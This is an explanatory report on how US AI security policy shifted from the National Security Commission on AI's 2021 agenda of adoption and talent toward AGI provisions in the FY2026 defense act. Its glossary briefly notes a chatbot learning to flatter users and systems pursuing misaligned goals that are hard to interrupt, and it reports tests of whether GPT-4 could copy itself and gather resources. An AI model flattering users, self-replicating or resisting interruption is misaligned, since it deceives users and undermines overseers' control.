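# How Washington's AI security agenda moved from the National Security Commission on AI to AGI

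## What changed in Washington's AI security policy, and the terms needed to follow it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body of 15 commissioners that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president on artificial intelligence and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Between 2019 and 2021 the commissioners gave Washington a shared agenda. They wanted much faster adoption, meaning the use of existing AI in the daily work of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and they wanted the country to beat China in the competition for people who build AI. Since then, official documents have shifted toward the most powerful general-purpose systems, the computing power behind them, and the prospect of machines that equal people at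 almost any mental work.

Between 2021 and 2025, more general AI went from a distant research goal to something Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for. On 1 March 2021 the members of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) approved their final report and, as Defense One reported in *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), called for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The technology chapter of NSCAI's *Final Report* lists five directions for the next decade of research, and more general AI comes last, after goals such as teamwork between people and machines and smaller, more efficient chips. An NSCAI draft from that January described breakthroughs in more general AI as "decades away". Less than five years later, on 18 December 2025, a defense act became law with a section on such systems, reproduced in full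 as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The section orders the Pentagon's most senior leaders, including generals and under secretaries, to write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but it does not predict when those systems will arrive.

### The terms

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can use for many different tasks. Previously, an engineer who wanted software to spot trucks in drone video would train a model on labeled pictures of trucks, and the next task needed new data and usually a new model. The commissioners had this older practice in mind when they described machine learning as a way to train models for "specific problem domains". Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021, five months after the commission's final report.

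A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that learns mainly by predicting text. During training, the model predicts the next word fragment in a passage, and a computer adjusts the model slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The computer repeats this over a large part of the written internet. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a passage.

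Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without repeating the training, so the theft of weights is a security problem in its own right.

Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. The six is there because, for each fragment, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a guess and about four more when the computer corrects it. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on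 about 300 billion fragments, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Compute appeals to governments because it is easier to control than knowledge. It depends on physical chips, which few companies can make and customs officers can stop. The commissioners knew that hardware mattered, but they called talent "the most essential requirement" of AI because people create everything else. By May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was treating "compute policy" as a field with two halves, in which the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to some countries and promotes them to others (CNAS, 2026).

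A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable in existence at the time. Models lose the label as more capable ones appear. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 and is nowhere near it now. Officials also apply the word to companies, as when the Pentagon announced contracts with four "frontier AI" firms in July 2025. A defense official told Task & Purpose, for its article *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*, that the phrase referred to companies that lead the development of the most advanced models and study their benefits and risks. This kind of definition depends on a firm's standing in the industry and provides no test for whether a particular model is a frontier model.

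In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Official definitions vary. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that advises Congress, wrote of systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk. An earlier version of the 2025 defense bill required only the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks, as an analysis in Lawfare points out, and the final law contains no definition. DefenseScoop borrowed one from IBM to explain the bill in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. A system that wrote software and sifted intelligence reports as well as an expert, but could not run a project for a month, might count as AGI under the bill's earlier wording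 but would not under the commission's. The Federation of American Scientists, in a paper on a discussion of AGI and global risk (*January 2026 AGI Global Risk*), called the concept contested and tied the dangers to growing reasoning ability and autonomy, with no single milestone at which they begin.

Superintelligence ordinarily means AI far beyond the best human performance in nearly every field, but the White House uses "super intelligence" much more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use that phrase, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence"; the Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. According to a legal note on Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term for now keeps the old one's legal definition, which covers any machine-based system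 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. Software that forecasts when a truck will need new brakes is therefore "super intelligence", and the term's appearance in a federal document is no evidence that the writer expects superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

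Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what they intended. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. The Federation of American Scientists connects the two when it describes systems that pursue misaligned objectives in ways that are hard to detect or interrupt.

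Both ideas have reached the Pentagon. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Some people in his department may weigh these risks differently. DiMolfetta (2026) covered a survey in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, and nearly half of its respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. Dozens of all respondents put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. These results describe only the people who answered and cannot be generalized to the government's workforce.

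### Who makes the policy

Congress makes AI security policy mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law it passes each year. The act sets rules and authorizes spending, while separate laws supply the money. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Congress treats the act as one of the few bills it must pass, so members attach AI provisions that might never pass alone. The act for fiscal year 2019 effectively barred the government from using certain equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also created the commission, according to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*. The act for fiscal year 2026 has a subtitle on AI and nearly two dozen AI provisions, including a ban on products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National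 Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

The president acts through executive orders, which direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress and can be revoked by the next president. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) later listed a January order to "reverse" Biden's AI policies among his achievements. Orders typically list tasks with deadlines. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to prioritize the cybersecurity of military information systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Presidents also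 sign national security memoranda on defense and intelligence matters. In one, NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls. It decides which chips and chipmaking machines American firms need a license to sell abroad, and it can also apply the controls to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

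The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, makes AI policy through its contracts. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Contract terms can settle questions that no law has settled, such as what the military may do with a company's model. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over the terms of their contract. ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* that the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 with its programs unchanged.

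Advisory commissions and think tanks cannot order anything, so their influence comes from having text ready when someone in office needs it. The NSCAI attached draft legislation and draft executive orders to its recommendations, and Congress adopted a number of those recommendations in the defense act for 2021, before the final report came out. When the commission dissolved, Schmidt founded the private Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue the work. SCSP's interests shifted with the field, and its *AGI Memo* (2025) compares how well the American and Chinese governments have organized themselves to benefit from AGI and names two Beijing institutes that openly pursue it.

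### The setting, 2017 to 2019

The commission based its agenda on events just before its creation. On 20 July 2017, China's State Council issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan led Washington to treat AI, until then a research field, as a contest with a deadline. The commissioners' draft describes how Beijing backed "national champion" firms, including Huawei and Baidu, to develop AI at home and capture markets abroad.

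The Pentagon had begun its best-known AI program three months earlier, in April 2017. Work, then deputy secretary, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, known as Project Maven, to use software to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the technology. After its employees learned of this in 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. Maven continued with other suppliers. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, now searches satellite and drone imagery and location data to find targets for artillery and other weapons.

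The protest showed that the engineers the Pentagon most needed worked for companies that could refuse it, and that it had few of its own. That same month, the Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was meant to spread projects like Maven across the department and became part of the CDAO in 2022. Congress created the commission in August 2018. At the time, the obvious problems were adoption and talent, and the AI in question was mostly image-recognition software.

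### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-3 was the first sign that this picture of AI would not last. OpenAI's researchers had trained it only to predict text, but when they typed in a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, it continued the pattern without further training. The same model could also answer questions and do simple arithmetic.

The commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper as a breakthrough that few people would have predicted five years earlier, and wrote of text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". Their draft also mentions a model writing computer code from a verbal description. But they treated these abilities as progress in handling language. In the same chapter, they listed as one limit of machine learning that models learn narrow tasks and fail to generalize to related ones, although the GPT-3 paper was early evidence that models were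 starting to overcome this limit.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It was a smaller technical advance than its fame suggests, because programmers had been able to use similar models for months. OpenAI had trained this one to hold a conversation and put it on a free website, and by a widely repeated estimate it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Members of Congress no longer needed a briefing to form a view of language models, since they could question one themselves and see that it sometimes stated falsehoods confidently.

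GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and showed how fast the models were improving. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth; critics later put the GPT-4 figure lower. Two other parts of the company's technical report mattered more for policy. OpenAI's engineers had forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, which suggested that more compute would improve ability fairly predictably. The company also withheld the model's size, its design and the compute it had used, citing competition and safety. A government that wanted to know which models were strongest and how they were built would now have to ask developers, or compel them to answer. OpenAI had also let outside testers check whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources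 on its own. They found it ineffective at this, but a company's product documents now covered the possibility of losing control of a model.

Part of the change came before ChatGPT. The Commerce Department issued its broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released the product.

### Timeline

- April 2017: the Pentagon starts Project Maven.
- 20 July 2017: China's State Council issues its national AI plan.
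- June 2018: Google decides to leave Maven; the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center opens.
- August 2018: Congress creates the NSCAI in the defense act for fiscal 2019.
- November 2019: the commissioners send Congress their "initial assessment", NSCAI's *Interim Report*.
- 1 March 2021: the commissioners approve their final report.
- October 2021: the commission dissolves, and the SCSP continues its work.
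- 7 October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- August 2023: the Pentagon forms Task Force Lima to study its use of language models.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 19 November 2024: the U.S.-China commission urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.
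- January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- July 2025: the White House issues America's AI Action Plan, with nearly a hundred federal actions; the Pentagon signs up four frontier AI companies.
- 18 December 2025: the defense act for fiscal 2026 becomes law, with its committee on AGI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".
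- 13 November 2026: the CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.
- 31 January 2027: the Pentagon's report on AGI and other advanced AI is due in Congress.

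## The National Security Commission on AI and its 2021 final report

Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 defense act, which created the commission, required it to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence", along with machine learning and associated technologies, for national security and defense, as quoted in Chinascope's *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*. The commissioners also had to consider the ethics and risks of military AI, but their main instruction was to advance the technology, and people who start from that instruction will tend to see delay as the chief danger. The law's definition of AI covered any system "designed to think or act like a human", so the commissioners could study general AI, although Congress did not name it.

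### The fifteen commissioners

The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the commissioners. Under the law, the defense secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees, including the armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers, chose one each. Some legislators therefore helped choose the commission and would later decide what to do with its advice. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing with four commissioners, the presiding member introduced the commission as "created by this committee".

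Besides Schmidt and Work, four members worked for companies that sell cloud computing to the government. Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Chris Darby was chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. Gilman Louie, by then a private investor, had been In-Q-Tel's first chief. Jason Matheny had directed IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

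Three more members came from research institutes: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, William Mark of SRI International and Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. José-Marie Griffiths was president of Dakota State University, Mignon Clyburn had served on the Federal Communications Commission, and Katharina McFarland had been an assistant secretary of defense for acquisition. No commissioner worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, the best-known laboratories then openly pursuing AGI, although Google's parent company owned DeepMind.

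Some of the commission's staff came from the agencies it was examining. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari thanked departments for lending civilian and military personnel and for explaining their missions. The borrowed staff gave the commission people who knew how the Pentagon buys software. They may also have led it to start from the agencies' own view of their problems, which was that they needed more money and more skilled staff.

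### Conflicts of interest and the transparency lawsuit

During the commission's first year, the Pentagon was choosing a supplier for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle wanted it, and each had an executive on the commission. Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until June 2019 and owned Alphabet shares worth billions of dollars. In October 2022, CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, and Congress had wanted people from the industry on the commission. Critics objected that the public could not see these investments while he was advising the government to spend more on AI.

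Some of the advice favored the members' employers. The commissioners wrote that the government must become "a better customer", and they proposed $100 million to speed up the Pentagon's buying of commercial AI for office work. Other proposals, such as a new federal university, did not obviously benefit any company. The conflict of interest makes the evidence behind the advice more important, though it does not show that the advice was wrong. Several key claims rest on the members' own writing. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) claims that China had already caught up in parts of AI, citing an article that Schmidt wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, cites a paper by Moore in its account of AI's components and also credits him with the remark that the question is no longer how the technology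 works.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019 when it did not get them. The government's lawyers argued that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, did not apply to the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December that it did, because Congress had set up the commission as an "independent establishment" of the government, a type of body the act covers. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission was also a federal advisory committee, which by law must open its meetings and publish its working papers.

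By its own final count, NSCAI held five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The sessions were a small part of two years' work, and members reveal less about their disagreements when voting on a finished text than when drafting it. The drafts are more useful than the sessions because readers can compare the January text with the report the commissioners published in March.

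### The argument of the report

The commission voted unanimously on 1 March 2021 to approve its final report, according to its press release, which Datanami published as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report is about 750 pages long, according to the American Institute of Physics. Sixteen chapters present the conclusions, and much of the rest is detailed plans for carrying them out.

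The commissioners' argument begins with what kind of technology AI is. In the January draft, they called it "a very different kind of general purpose technology", meaning one that, like electricity, nearly every industry can use. By March they had dropped the comparison, and NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says AI is "not even comparable" to a technology like electricity, though it keeps Thomas Edison's remark that electricity was "a field of fields".

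The commissioners concluded that if AI is useful almost everywhere, the country that puts it to use first gains the most, even if others can read the same research papers. They wrote in the NSCAI draft that many of the largest effects would come from learning to use existing algorithms, some of them more than a decade old. They called this work "a slog" because engineers have to gather data, make laboratory software reliable enough for field use, and connect it to old equipment in organizations that resist change. On this view, an army gains more from installing ordinary image recognition in every unit than from owning the best model in a laboratory.

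The commissioners wrote in January that China was an AI peer "in some areas of research and applications". In March, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called it a peer "in many areas" and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. The draft explains how a lead could reinforce itself. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts more users, until a few platforms dominate. The commissioners feared that if these platforms were Chinese, Beijing could collect foreigners' data and use other countries' dependence to pressure them.

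The commissioners did not want to break off relations with China. The two countries shared researchers, supply chains and investors, unlike the Americans and Soviets during the space race, and the commissioners thought that cutting ties that helped basic research would do more harm than good. They preferred narrower measures, such as export controls and checks on foreign investment. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that they also wanted a coalition of democracies on technology and regular high-level talks with China. They doubted that American companies could keep the lead in AI on their own, and the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021) quoted their phrase "meshing government and private sector efforts to win".

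The third step is that the government was too slow to play its part. According to the draft, it trailed businesses in most kinds of AI, including the automation of routine office work. The commissioners named mostly mundane causes: too few technical staff, buying rules unsuited to software, poor networks and badly kept data. Schmidt and Work added that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated, because they had seen large institutions adopt AI. The comparison with business is only partly fair, because a military system that misidentifies a target can kill people, while a retailer whose software recommends the wrong product loses a sale. The commissioners partly conceded this when they borrowed a basketball coach's rule to be quick without hurrying.

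The commission's remedy was to make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. In summarizing its second chapter, NSCAI's *The Final Report* says that the *foundations* for widespread use of AI across the Defense Department should be in place by then. The third chapter adds that the armed forces would still be at a disadvantage without new ways of fighting. A department could meet the goal with good data, networks and trained staff before it had changed how it fought. "AI-ready" was such a loose standard that in 2025 officials could reasonably disagree about whether they had met it.

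The report's sixteen chapters fall into two equal parts. The first, on defending the country, covers new threats, the foundations for military AI, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff in government, trust in AI systems, and civil liberties. The second, on technology competition, covers overall strategy, talent, research, intellectual property, chips, technology protection, alliances, and related fields such as biotechnology. The report discusses AI safety mainly as the reliability of systems that agencies use. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* reduced the report to the message in its headline, which describes the first part well but omits the second part's aim of reorganizing much of the country's research and industry.

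The commissioners expected that democracies would also be judged on how they used AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), they believed public trust depended on respect for privacy and civil rights, and Schmidt had told Congress that the United States must offer a "democratic model" in response to digital authoritarianism.

### The AI stack and the case for talent

The commissioners described AI as a "stack" of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Software that finds vehicles in drone video, for example, needs all six. Engineers design and maintain it (talent). They need thousands of frames with the vehicles marked (data), and chips to train and run the model (hardware). A mathematical procedure turns the marked frames into a model (algorithms). An analyst needs a screen that shows where the vehicles are (application), and the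 software has to work with existing cameras, networks and orders (integration). In their chapter on AI in context, the commissioners warned that people had usually underestimated integration.

They considered talent "the most essential requirement" because it was the source of the other five elements, and they saw two shortages of it. The country had too few researchers who could make new discoveries, a problem covered in chapter 10. There was also a shortage inside the government, covered in chapter 6, which Schmidt and Work called the greatest single obstacle to buying, building and using AI for national security. The argument about the government shortage is easier to defend, since an agency without engineers can hardly tell whether a contractor's product works.

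The draft's evidence for the national shortage is poor. The commissioners wrote that the world's best scientists "may be staying home or migrating elsewhere", and supported this with figures from Matheny's center at Georgetown. By their account, 39 percent of international students declined American offers in 2018 to study at home, and 59 percent did so to study in another country. These figures add up to 98 percent, which cannot be the share of all international students with American offers who declined them. They must describe some narrower group, perhaps students who had already declined, so they do not show how many people the country was losing.

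The reasoning also has a gap, since people may not be the scarcest element even though they create the other five. A university may have excellent researchers but be unable to pay for the chips to train a large model. The commissioners knew of such cases and cited a 2020 study of the growing "compute divide" between rich companies and ordinary universities. Had they ranked the elements by what was holding back the most advanced research, hardware might have come first. But they were concerned with a government full of old systems and short of engineers, and talent was a reasonable answer to that problem. The report gave hardware its own chapter, which proposed perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking.

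### The main recommendations and their cost

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* sets out what the commissioners wanted Congress to spend. They described all the sums as first estimates.

| Proposal | Recommended sum |
|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| National Technology Foundation | $30 million to set up; then $1 billion in fiscal 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
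| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year |
| New National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
| Technology for the intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year for about a decade |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | $16 million a year |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |

Most of the money goes to research, including $62 billion over five years for non-defense research. In their letter, Schmidt and Work described $40 billion as "a modest down payment". They did not break that number down, but it equals the sum of the highest yearly amounts for civilian research ($32 billion) and Pentagon research ($8 billion). They expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and pointed out that President Dwight Eisenhower's $10 billion for the interstate highways would be $96 billion in 2021 money.

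NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) proposed a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency that would have worked beside the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities. The new foundation was meant to take larger risks and move discoveries from the laboratory to the market. Inventions often fail at this stage because they are too applied for a research grant and too unproven for investors. The foundation would have funded more than AI. The commissioners recommended a 2024 budget of $10 billion for it, more than the $8 billion they wanted for all non-defense AI research that year, so the two lines of the table overlap and cannot simply be added.

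The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 3.4 percent of its budget on science and technology, up from 2.3 percent, the Computing Research Association reported. Congress fell far short of the target for non-defense AI research. By fiscal 2025 the government was spending roughly $3.3 billion on it, against the $16 billion recommended for that year, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

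The talent proposals cost far less. The Digital Service Academy would have trained civilian technologists for the government, and ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* noted that the commissioners modeled it on the five military academies. Members of the National Reserve Digital Corps would have kept their ordinary jobs and worked for the government at least 38 days a year. The commissioners also wanted permanent corps of technologists inside the agencies, which Davis Wright Tremaine compared to the Army Medical Corps. An engineer could then make a career of technical work, as an army doctor does of medicine, without having to move into general management to be promoted.

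Even if Congress had founded the academy in 2021, a student on a four-year course could hardly have joined an agency before 2025, when the agencies were supposed to be ready. Changes to immigration law would have increased the number of researchers within a few years, and they needed no line in the funding table. The commissioners proposed green cards, which give the right to live and work permanently in the United States, for foreign students who earned doctorates in science and technology at American universities. They also wanted Congress to double the number of employment-based green cards, which the law limits to about 140,000 a year. Both proposals depended on agreement in Congress, which had failed for decades to pass a major immigration reform.

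The Technology Competitiveness Council was the cheapest item in the table above and perhaps the most ambitious. The commissioners thought no single department could run an AI strategy, because the choices involved defense, trade and research, and only the White House could settle disputes among departments. Schmidt and Work compared the council to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president.

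### The passage on more general AI

The passage "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" is the last item in the list of research directions in the chapter on AI in context. In the final report it opens, exactly as in January, with the observation that AI had shown "narrow and deep competencies" unlike those of people. The NSCAI draft then names three things that people do and AI did not: learn without labeled examples, carry skills from one task to another, and reason with a large store of common sense. The commissioners wrote that "some researchers" use the phrase artificial general intelligence for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise.

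The commissioners then described a dispute over how human-like AI might be achieved. Some specialists expected particular breakthroughs to lead to it, while others thought the field would gradually widen the range of things machines can do. The commissioners took no side, but wrote that either path would require significant progress in the other research areas they had listed, and that success would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". In the January draft, the passage ends with the judgment that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed" and the advice that the country should still study such systems and work to achieve them.

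The estimate of decades has no footnote. It is also hard to reconcile with the dispute just before it, because if generality comes gradually, there may be no single breakthrough to predict. Two pages earlier, the commissioners had written that forecasting AI is difficult and that recent progress in language had surprised almost everyone. Long estimates were common at the time, but this one is more confident than the rest of the chapter.

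The commissioners cited two articles listing companies working on AGI, one from a blogging platform and one from a trade magazine, to support their statement that some people were already trying to build more general AI. They cited no research paper or plan from the laboratories themselves. This is thin support compared with the testimony, translated documents and policy studies cited in the notes on China, and it suggests that the staff had spent little time on AGI.

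People who had worked for the commission later remembered more interest in AGI. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, wrote that many on their team had followed AGI since the commission's early days. They also credited the commissioners with the idea of a "more-general" stage between present AI and AGI. In the January draft, at least, "more general AI" and AGI are two names for roughly the same distant goal. Some of the staff may well have followed the subject closely, but there is little sign of it in the recommendations. The passage recommends pursuing general AI but doesn't address what to do if someone succeeded, and the funding table has no line for either.

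### What the commissioners took from GPT-3

The NSCAI draft cited the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, twice, and the March text kept the citation about the model's human-like prose. The title refers to the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, but the commissioners used the paper as evidence of the quality of machine writing. Their discussion of new ways of learning, where that ability belongs, deals mostly with other methods, such as combining neural networks with hand-written rules, generating artificial data, and training on fewer labeled examples.

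In their passage on general AI, the commissioners found three human abilities missing from AI. GPT-3 already had two of them in a weak form, learning without labels and carrying skills over to new tasks. It often lacked the third, common sense, so it did not prove them wrong. But it was a reason to ask whether training the same kind of model on more text with more compute would make it more general, which the commissioners did not discuss.

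The commissioners drew the more limited conclusion that, with investment in AI still growing, there was "no AI slowdown in sight—only new horizons for deployed AI". The draft's table of current uses lists language as one of six areas, alongside prediction, planning, computer vision, simulation and the automation of office tasks. The examples range from programs that write code to cameras that monitor livestock. They also hoped for live translation of languages with few written records and for machines that could summarize information and talk with human coworkers. These are all uses of better language tools, and the commissioners did not consider that a single language model might take over work in several of the other areas.

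Schmidt and Work came closer to the later debate when they worried that the soaring need for computing power would leave the largest breakthroughs to "only a few big companies and powerful states." Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners stressed how widely AI was spreading, with free software and ordinary graphics chips within reach of criminals and small states. Both can be true, since using a finished model takes far less computing power than training a leading one. In the chapter on innovation, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commissioners responded to the concentration of research by calling for a national research infrastructure that would give more researchers the computing power and data they lacked. The funding table sets aside $30 million a year for the plan to build it, the National AI Research Resource.

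## Alignment and loss of control in the commission's work

Two chapters of the commission's final report come closest to what researchers call AI safety: chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, and chapter 7, on when people can rely on an AI system. In both, the commissioners worried mainly that a system would fail at its task, or that people would misjudge or misuse it. They wrote far less about alignment, the problem of a system that works well but pursues a goal its makers did not intend. NSCAI also saw delay as a danger, warning in its January draft that slow adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation".

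### Justified confidence

The title of chapter 7 borrows the phrase "justified confidence" from an engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence in a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The commissioners gave a practical reason to care about this in NSCAI's official summary, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. If AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, they wrote, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress will not pay for them.

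The commissioners mostly described failures of software that recognizes and sorts things. A program that looks for tanks can mistake a truck for a tank or miss a tank that is there. Such programs are often brittle, meaning they work well on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, and engineers find it hard to predict where they will fail. Opponents can also fool them. The commissioners called for more research on robustness and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. They wanted engineers to build systems that check their own data, monitor for anomalies and undergo "aggressive stress testing".

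People can also fail by trusting the software too much or too little. An operator who has seen it get a hundred images right may stop checking its work, and one who has seen it make an obvious mistake may ignore a correct warning. The commissioners wanted national laboratories to study how people and machines work together, including when each should hand control to the other.

The commissioners also thought that the old ways of testing military equipment could not provide enough assurance for AI. Engineers can check ordinary software against the rules a programmer wrote, but a trained model has no such rules to check. The commissioners asked the Pentagon to test systems continuously, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement standards, to supply metrics and tools. They also recommended that every national security agency appoint a full-time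 senior official for responsible AI. Only the Pentagon had a dedicated official, and employees elsewhere usually did the work part-time as volunteers.

Chapter 7 condenses a longer set of practices, which the commission issued in abridged form as *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and published again the next April as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Pentagon already had its own principles, which came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that Schmidt also chaired. The board wanted military AI to be "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable". The wording that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a governable system that shows unintended behavior. This comes close to the problem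 of losing control, but it assumes that people will notice the behavior and that their attempt to stop the system will work.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* supported autonomous weapons, provided that a human commander or operator authorized their use and engineers had designed and tested them properly. The commissioners judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this, and saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally strict ones. They opposed a global ban, partly because no country could verify compliance without inspecting the code in other countries' weapons.

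Once a person had authorized an attack on a target or a group of targets, the weapon could carry out the remaining steps alone, without approval for every shot. The commissioners thought that a weapon might need more frequent approval in a city, where conditions change quickly, than under water or in space. They also argued that AI could save civilians, citing a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties came from mistaking the target.

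Critics thought this too optimistic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commissioners' view with that of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubted that fully autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, noted that the user of such a weapon does not choose a specific target, and argued that the commissioners could have looked harder at what this unpredictability means for civilians.

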